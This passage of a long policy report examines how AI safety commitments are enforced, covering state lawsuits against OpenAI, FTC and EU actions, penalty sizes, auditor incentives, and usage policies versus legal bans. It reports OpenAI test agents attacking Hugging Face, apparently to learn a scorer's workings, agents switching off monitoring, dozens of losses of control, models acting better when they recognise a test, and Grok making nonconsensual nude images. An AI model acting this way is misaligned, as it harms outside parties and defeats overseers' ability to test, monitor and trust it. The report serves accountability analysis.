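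Uthmeier's June suit was mainly about ChatGPT's users. It accused OpenAI of hiding the product's risks, including from children, and came after prosecutors had read the chat logs of the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University. On September 28 he went much further, asking for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he also wants the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

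Uthmeier used the industry's calls for regulation as evidence. He wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that Florida was answering their cry for help. But a company that says competition makes it unsafe to act alone is usually asking for rules that bind its competitors too. An order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic and Google free to continue.

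OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models, as it had announced three days before Uthmeier filed. The pause may weaken the case for an urgent order, but an order would still matter because OpenAI can now resume whenever it is confident in its safeguards, and under an injunction an outsider would have to agree. Uthmeier would also need to persuade a Highlands County judge to stop work done largely in other states, which would raise constitutional questions about how far Florida's authority extends.

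The case has moved slowly. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The injunction request was pending at the end of that month (FOX 13, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A late-October Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, still described the injunction as a request and mentioned no ruling.

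Other states have mostly asked questions or sued over harm to users. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a group of attorneys general sent it the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety test. METR later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, so the letter may have been wrong about the motive, though the attack itself is undisputed. Later that August, Alabama issued its own subpoena over what its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Associated Press reports that when California filed its suit, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT for allegedly hurting children, giving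 dangerous medical advice and encouraging self-harm. British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting.

These cases have identifiable victims, whose families and doctors can describe what happened to them. Prosecutors have been much quicker to act on such injuries than on promises about rare catastrophes. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern because the attack also had a victim.

### The FTC's investigation

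On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. When the official confirmed the investigation, the FTC had not accused any of the companies of breaking the law, and it can close an investigation without filing a case.

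An FTC case over a safety promise might cost a company little at first. Under its main statute, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually negotiates an order instead, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had violated the order.

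An order of this kind would fix one of the worst weaknesses of a safety framework, which is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own policies whenever they like. They would need consent from the FTC or a court to change a federal order. If the FTC found that a company had misdescribed its testing, it could write the description into an order and require the company to test that way for 20 years. That is a long time to keep one testing method in such a young field, so the order would need a way to update the technical details.

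### What the EU's AI Office has done

The AI Office sent requests for information to AI companies in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly plans to open formal investigations. None of these steps is a finding that a company broke the law.

Still, a company that ignores a formal information request from the AI Office, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can face the same maximum fine under the AI Act as one that fails to reduce a serious risk. If OpenAI had answered such a request with blog posts and redacted messages, as Bonta says it answered his subpoenas, the Commission could have tried to fine it for the answer alone, without first proving that the tests were unsafe.

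The Act also provides a way to make voluntary promises enforceable. Before ordering a company to act, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with it. If the company offers commitments to reduce a serious risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Act is less suited to accidents during research because it generally exempts testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. CBS News reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face test had not been released to the public. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover work on that model, though the released model gives the AI Office a firmer basis for its questions.

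### What the fines amount to

A fine that would ruin a start-up can be trivial for a large developer. The table shows the maximum penalties for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it back in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1m per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3m per violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
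| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation and defendant | 0.0000125% | 4 seconds |
| Florida, as sought in its suit | $10,000 per violation | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | 3% | 11 days |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's, and it rises with revenue. If revenue doubled to $40 billion, the company would earn back SB 53's maximum fine in 13 minutes, while the EU's would still take 11 days.

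The total owed under the $2,500 penalty depends on what counts as a violation, so it could be larger than it looks beside the other penalties in the previous table. The table below applies four ways of counting violations to California's case and assumes that both named defendants pay the full amount. No court has chosen any of these methods, and the million people in the last row are also an assumption.

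| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5m |
| Each hostile action in that attack | 17,000 | $85m |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety statement | 1,000,000 | $5bn |

California's courts have often favored the larger counts in deception cases. In 1973 the state's supreme court ruled that a door-to-door encyclopedia seller could owe a penalty for every customer who heard its false sales pitch. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading information about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per misleading communication, and the appeals court upheld it for about 242,000 of them. At the full $2,500, the total would have been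 about $604 million, almost exactly the EU's maximum for the company in the example.

Judges have discretion over the amount, however, and customers are probably less likely to read a safety blog post than a sales brochure for a medical implant. Many ChatGPT users have probably never read about OpenAI's sandboxes. The state could more easily prove thousands of violations if the misleading claims had appeared in contracts or on pages that customers had to read before signing up. The fine in a deception case therefore depends partly on how widely a company advertised its promise, which gives the company a reason to put its most demanding commitments in long documents that few people open.

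### Court orders and exclusion from the market

For a rich company, an order to stop or change its work can cost more than any of these fines. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue expects its next model to bring in another $10 billion a year. Each month of delay would cost it about $830 million in sales, more than the EU's maximum fine. An order can also require a company to fix the danger itself, such as a leaky sandbox used to test agents. The company could pay a fine and keep using the sandbox, but it would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed an order to fix it.

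Exclusion from a market works in a similar way. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from the EU, 44 days of exclusion would cost it sales equal to the maximum fine, and six months would cost it $2.5 billion. On a smaller scale, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI then added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check, and it restored the service after about four weeks. The authority didn't fine the company until December 2024. The fine was €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

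Regulators can block a chatbot for a month in its first year more easily than they can withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and ministries use every day. The more the public depends on a product, the more excluding it from the market hurts people who did nothing wrong, so companies know that regulators will hesitate. If a company sees a 5% chance of losing $2.5 billion through exclusion and a 25% chance of a $600 million fine, the expected losses are $125 million and $150 million, so the fine deters it slightly more. A regulator that wants its orders taken seriously probably needs milder sanctions that it is willing to use, such as a ban on new customers, a delay to the next release or an outside monitor at the company's expense.

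Courts also have to know what to order. Bonta wants better monitoring and more secure testing, and a judge would need experts to say when OpenAI had achieved them. Uthmeier's proposal would be even harder to apply, because the independent third party would have to decide whether each new model was safe enough to develop, and experts disagree about that.

Removing a product from sale also does not affect a model that a company runs only for its own researchers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, which OpenAI could have run even if it had no customers in Europe. If a California judge ordered OpenAI to secure its testing environments, the order would apply where the accident began.

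## Whether outside auditors and inspectors can tell if a company complies

A court order, a statute or a company's own safety framework does little good unless someone can tell whether the company is following it. Governments often leave that check to an external auditor, a body outside the company. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client.

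The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board but still let the companies hire and pay them. Congress also didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The four economists tested a reform meant to change auditors' incentives fundamentally, because they knew of none anywhere that had done so.

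### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have yearly audits since 1996, when its High Court decided that government inspections weren't enough. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

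Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they paid more to the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers'.

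Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report for the study's funder, shows that auditors put 73% of their soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

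Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant hadn't chosen them. This is strong evidence that the improvement came partly from the terms of the job, and not only from which firms took it. A government that wants honest AI audits should therefore consider the auditor's contract at least as carefully as its reputation.

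The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those plants. The private auditors' findings mattered to the plants because the state could act on them.

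Honest auditors can't help when a company files no report, and this problem remained after the reform. In each year, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group filed no audit, much the same share as in the other group, and many of them went unpunished.

### Why the parts belong together

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others to work well. Rechecks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

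An invented example shows why. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI developer and hopes to keep the work for five years. An unfavorable report carries a 60% chance of losing that $10 million, so honesty costs the auditor $6 million on average. A regulator rechecks one audit in five, and an auditor caught lying loses $20 million of other business. Lying therefore costs $4 million on average, which is $2 million less than honesty. The regulator would have to recheck more than 30% of audits to make lying more expensive. If someone else assigned the auditor and guaranteed its fee, an honest report would cost the auditor nothing, and even rare rechecks would be enough to deter lying.

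The Gujarat reform was also cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year and rechecks another $180. They value the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per plant, but they call their estimates of both costs and benefits tentative and don't claim to have shown a net benefit. Repeating an AI safety test would cost far more than repeating a water sample, but it would still be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

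### Why extra inspections did little

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat with government inspectors. They took about 960 plants, including those in the audit study, and had the regulator's retired staff make extra visits to a random half. Those plants received 3.14 inspections a year, compared with 1.39 for the others.

The inspectors found more violations at the more heavily inspected plants. The regulator cited these plants an average of 0.35 times each during the experiment, compared with 0.15 times for the rest, and threatened to close nearly twice as many. However, it didn't disconnect more of them from electricity or water, or make more of them install costly equipment. In the preliminary results, pollution fell about half as much as in the audit experiment, and the drop could have been due to chance.

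The economists first suspected that penalties were too many steps removed from an inspection to deter plants. Their final study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), gives more weight to which plants the inspectors visited. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The extra visits were assigned at random, so many went to plants that had little to hide. In the economists' simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

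Assigning auditors to plants at random therefore helped, because it stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, but random selection was a poor way to choose which plants to inspect. The results also don't show that private auditors do better than public inspectors. The regulator still knew too little about which plants were dirty. Accurate audits could supply some of that information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

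An AI regulator would have only about a dozen frontier developers to watch, so it could visit all of them, but it would still have to choose what to inspect. A large developer runs enormous numbers of tests, and an inspector who opened the records at random would mostly read about agents following instructions. Inspectors can use incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts to decide where to start, so the parts of the state laws that cover these are more useful to a government that has inspectors than to one that only waits for complaints.

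### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates before using the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The auditor compares how often the tool favors people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, but the city's law sets no minimum.

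For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked up 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. From these counts alone, about 95% of the employers appeared to be breaking the law.

The students couldn't show that any of the employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use hiring software at all, and one that does largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so two employers could rent identical software and only one might need an audit. Other employers might have sent their notices by email, still been looking for an auditor, or paid for an audit and kept it secret. The researchers call this "null compliance",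 meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but not that any employer doesn't.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a worse result had good reason not to publish it. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. When a rule requires companies to publish evidence against themselves, the penalty for withholding it needs to be larger than what they would lose by publishing it.

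Auditors also had trouble examining the software. Most employers rent it from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* reports that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the training data or how the software works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how an auditor gets access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A company can also leave some historical data out of the audit if it discloses the choice. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

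### The city as enforcer

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

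The department relied mostly on complaints, which seldom reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls were misrouted. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consulting firm that works on such audits. Even if the hotline had worked, few rejected candidates would have known that software had rejected them, let alone that the software needed an audit.

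The department replied that it didn't have the resources to do more and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which means little because it had hardly looked. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no such power, and any doubt about its powers gives the department an easy excuse for doing little.

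The American laws on frontier AI are better written in one respect, because they apply above thresholds of computing power and revenue, which a company can't escape by describing its product differently. But a developer can still decide whether a safeguard in its own framework applies. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards because it had decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy, just as a New York employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its managers. A framework would leave less to the company's judgment if it specified the test for such a condition and the score that triggers the safeguard.

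### Who would choose an AI company's auditor

The table compares the main proposals for checking AI developers with the Gujarat reform. Two of the proposals are California bills introduced in 2025, and the table describes one of these, SB 813, in its original form.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who decides which auditors qualify | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
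| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The state regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| White House Accord | Not stated, so probably the company | Not stated, so probably the company | Nobody | Independent directors; no duty to publish |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company, from auditors independent of it | The company | No state licensing system | At least the company and, in an investigation, the Attorney General |
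| California, AB 1405 | Not its subject | Not its subject | A state agency keeps a register of AI auditors | Mainly the company |
| California, SB 813 | The company, from bodies the state has approved | Probably the company, through fees | The Attorney General | The certifying body, which reports to the state |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | Depends on the agreement | The company | The company, and the public as far as the agreement allows |

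All of the AI arrangements leave the choice of auditor to the company, and none has a public body routinely repeat the auditor's tests. The Accord is closest to the old system in Gujarat, except that Gujarat certified its auditors and received their reports. Independent directors may press a company to fix a fault, but they owe their duties to the company and can't fine it.

Illinois also makes the audit a legal requirement, so a developer can't respond to a bad report by giving up audits. It can still look for a more lenient auditor the following year. The audits don't start until 2028, which gives the state time to write rules on how long an auditor may stay with one developer and whether it may sell that developer other services.

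AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrollment would be closer to registration than to licensing, because auditors wouldn't have to prove that they can find a dangerous flaw. The state could remove auditors from the register, but Gujarat had the same power and it wasn't enough on its own to keep auditors honest.

SB 813 was more ambitious. In its original version, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defense in some lawsuits over injuries their models caused. Certification was voluntary, and the defense was the incentive to seek it. If several bodies competed for developers' fees, the one with the easiest standard might attract the most business, and its certificate would give careless developers a defense against people they had hurt. The state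 could withdraw its approval from a lax body, but it would need something like Gujarat's rechecks to discover the problem.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to apply to AI, because few organizations can examine a frontier model, while the economists in Gujarat could draw from dozens of audit firms. A lottery among four candidates would still stop a developer from picking its favorite, but it might assign one that lacked the right skills or had worked for a rival. A public body could instead choose an auditor for each job and collect the fee from the developers. It could also hire a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The public body could be small, as long as the developers couldn't dismiss it.

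### Evaluators inside the company

Another weakness of ordinary audits is that the auditor sees only what the company shows it on a given day. Plants in Gujarat, for example, knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that morning. Embedded evaluators get around this by working inside a developer for months with an employee's access. If a safety test fails, they can see whether the company reports the failure or quietly runs the test again.

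OpenAI's written rules for its assessors should make it harder to suppress a finding. But as everyone involved knows, Anthropic and OpenAI can each choose not to invite their evaluators back.

Daily contact with a company may also make evaluators less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team may come to see a missed deadline as the team does. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

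Assessors can also have financial ties to AI companies. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is a business that develops tools for looking inside AI models, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Nothing suggests that this investment has affected Goodfire's work. But such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and the public can take them into account only if it knows about them.

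### What METR could see

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. METR could study the agents' actions and written reasoning, and so judge how many had joined in and why. No one could have learned this from the evidence on Hugging Face's side alone.

By contrast, California's attorney general says his subpoenas got him very little. If he is right, a nonprofit with the company's cooperation learned more about the agents than a prosecutor with legal powers did. A law that made all dealings with outsiders hostile might reduce this valuable cooperation. But OpenAI cooperated over an attack that the victim had already made public. Nobody can say how it would have treated an outsider who wanted to examine an incident that only OpenAI knew about.

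METR's access also had limits that greater skill could not remove. It depended on OpenAI for the internal records, and records can't by themselves prove that they are complete. Hugging Face's own logs could confirm what happened on its servers but not inside OpenAI. Since OpenAI's agents have sometimes been able to switch off monitoring, even an honest developer may hand over an incomplete log without knowing it.

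The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its behavior. METR was investigating one attack, not auditing OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework, and it couldn't have told the public about the dozens of other losses of control that OpenAI has since reported to California. An inspector with a standing right of access could have asked for the full list in July.

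### What remains uncertain with full access

An auditor with full access may still miss dangerous behavior. Suppose a model tries to get around its controls in one of every 1,000 tasks. An auditor who gives it 100 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no attempts (0.999 to the 100th power is about 0.90). With 1,000 tasks, the chance of missing the behavior is still 37%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to reduce it to 5%. If customers give the model a million similar tasks, they can expect about 1,000 attempts.

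That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in actual use. Developers and outside testers have both found that models sometimes recognize a test, and a model that does may behave better during it. A plant might likewise run its filters only on audit day, but Gujarat's engineers could turn up unannounced. Hiding a test from a model is harder, because the contents of the test may reveal what it is.

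Auditors also have trouble showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack may be unable to do it, or it may need better instructions, more time or another piece of software. The auditor can rule out only the methods it tried, and thousands of users will try others after the release. Pollution inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of soot in a chimney doesn't depend on how they test for it.

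Few people are good at checking whether AI companies comply, and most of them can earn more working for those companies. A public agency could pay better, borrow specialists from universities or share a team with other governments. New York's experience suggests that it would also have to make sure its officials consulted the specialists.

An auditor can check whether a developer followed a written process much more reliably than it can judge whether a model is safe. It can confirm that the developer ran the tests in its framework before launch, that the right executive signed the results, and that only approved staff could reach the model weights. It can't be as confident that the framework includes the right tests. Illinois mainly asks its auditors to check whether developers followed their processes, which is sensible as long as nobody treats a clean report as proof that a model is safe.

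Checking the process is still worthwhile, because a company that skips its own tests has broken its promise even if the model turns out to be safe. To avoid New York's problem, auditors should have to report separately which promises the company kept, which it broke, and which were too vague to check. Under that rule, an auditor might have flagged the ambiguous passage on autonomy in OpenAI's framework before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, when OpenAI could still have fixed the wording without having to defend a model it had already released.

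## Whether limits on how AI is used can be left to company policy

An audit can show whether a developer follows its own procedures, but a lot of the harm from AI depends on what customers do with a finished model. Developers try to limit this harm with usage policies, which are contractual rules on what customers may do. A government can also ban a use by law. In 2026, the law was stricter than usage policies on sexual deepfakes in Europe, but not on military AI in the United States.

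### How a usage policy works

A customer accepts the developer's usage policy by opening an account or signing a contract. Most policies forbid using the model for fraud, weapons or the sexual exploitation of children. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, run software that flags or blocks suspicious ones, and suspend the accounts of people who keep trying. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has all these safeguards, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

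Companies sometimes turn away customers even when it costs them money. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this figure comes from the company itself.

A usage policy binds only the customers of the company that wrote it, and a customer who dislikes it can go to a competitor. The company can also relax it for a customer it wants to keep. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the US military had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. When the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic helped the agency work around the refusals. Both exceptions were probably sensible (a public health agency,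 for example, has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs), but Anthropic settled them privately with each customer.

Monitoring works only if the developer can see what the model is doing. On the military version of Claude, the monitoring software records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. The California court therefore called the military usage policy a "purely contractual limit".

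The developer has even less control over a model whose weights anyone can download. It has no account to suspend, and a user with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer could sue for breach of the license, but it would first have to identify the user.

### What a legal ban changes

The EU's AI Act has banned eight uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases. The table compares such a ban with a company's usage policy.

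| | Usage policy | EU ban on a use |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The company's customers | Anyone who supplies the system in the EU, and professional users there |
| Who can act on a breach | The company | Public authorities, and in some cases the people harmed |
| Main sanctions | A closed account or a contract claim | Fines and removal from the market |
| Who can change it | The company | Legislators |
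| Hold on downloaded models | Very little | The same as on other models, if authorities can find the supplier or user |

Who can enforce a limit matters most when the injured person isn't a customer. If a stranger uses a chatbot to turn a woman's photograph into a nude, she can report the stranger to the developer. But she has no contract with the developer, so its usage policy gives her no claim against it if it ignores her.

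### What Grok produced

At the end of 2025, the usage policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing children. Around the same time, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, found they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly.

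Users generated thousands of nude images, including some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the number of sexually explicit images in the millions. The numbers differ partly because the sources define the images differently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That estimate included images of people in swimwear and didn't separate edited photographs of real people from images of invented people.

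Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Usage policies normally hold the customer responsible for misuse in this way. But xAI's own product had made the images, and its sister network had published them. The company could have prevented most of the harm by making Grok refuse such requests, as rival chatbots generally did.

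Governments used the laws they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general began one of xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on January 26. Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap because it covers social networks but not every kind of chatbot. Ofcom could examine what X had done about the images, but said it couldn't investigate their creation in the standalone Grok service.

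On January 9, X restricted Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers, and Britain's government called the change insulting to victims. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The company could therefore enforce its rule within days once it wanted to. It's hard to credit the usage policy for this, because it had been in force all along. The new factors were the public outcry and the involvement of regulators who could fine or block X.

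### The ban that began in December 2026

The scandal also led the EU to amend the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms, so "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it" (quoted in Entrevue).

Since December 2, 2026, no one may put on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban covers more than apps sold for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must also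 build in adequate safeguards against such use, for example by detecting abuse. A general chatbot that undresses people on request could therefore break the law even if its usage policy forbids the requests.

The wording may not cover some of the images Grok produced. It covers a person's intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but one of the best-known Grok images showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

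The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is $2.8 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. An undressing site with €2 million in revenue could owe at most €140,000, and an anonymous operator outside Europe may never pay it. Losing access to visitors and payments is probably the bigger threat to such sites.

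The Commission's first steps fit that reasoning. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. These companies have large European businesses to protect, and people find most apps through them. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, adds that Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group Witness wants oversight to include payment services too.

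National authorities and the EU's AI Office both enforce the ban. People can complain to them or go directly to court, so the woman in the earlier example no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. But UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their authorities fifteen months after the deadline, and that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. That is too early to judge how well the ban will work, but the threat of enforcement had not made the operators of those nine sites withdraw in advance.

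Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force large companies, at least, to think more about safeguards. That seems about right, since the companies with the most revenue in Europe have the most to lose. The police would find it nearly as hard as the developer would to notice someone running a downloaded model at home.

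### The features Chinese companies withdrew

In China, large companies changed their products before new rules took effect. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, bring in a human when a user talked about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering companionship to a child.

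The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. That month the South China Morning Post reported, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, would switch off a feature for creating human-like characters. Chinese regulators can have an app removed from stores or close a service, so companies have little reason to test whether they will enforce the rules. Withdrawing a feature is also the simplest way to comply, because the company then doesn't have to prove that its safeguards work.

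This is good evidence that a state can quickly change what companies offer, but it doesn't show that users became safer. To know that, researchers would need to compare how users fared before and after, including those who moved to a less careful service and those who had found the characters comforting. The draft also prohibited content that endangered national security or spread rumors that disturbed social order, and a company can comply fully with such a rule while protecting only the government.

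### When the government wanted fewer limits

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a person's involvement.

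On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

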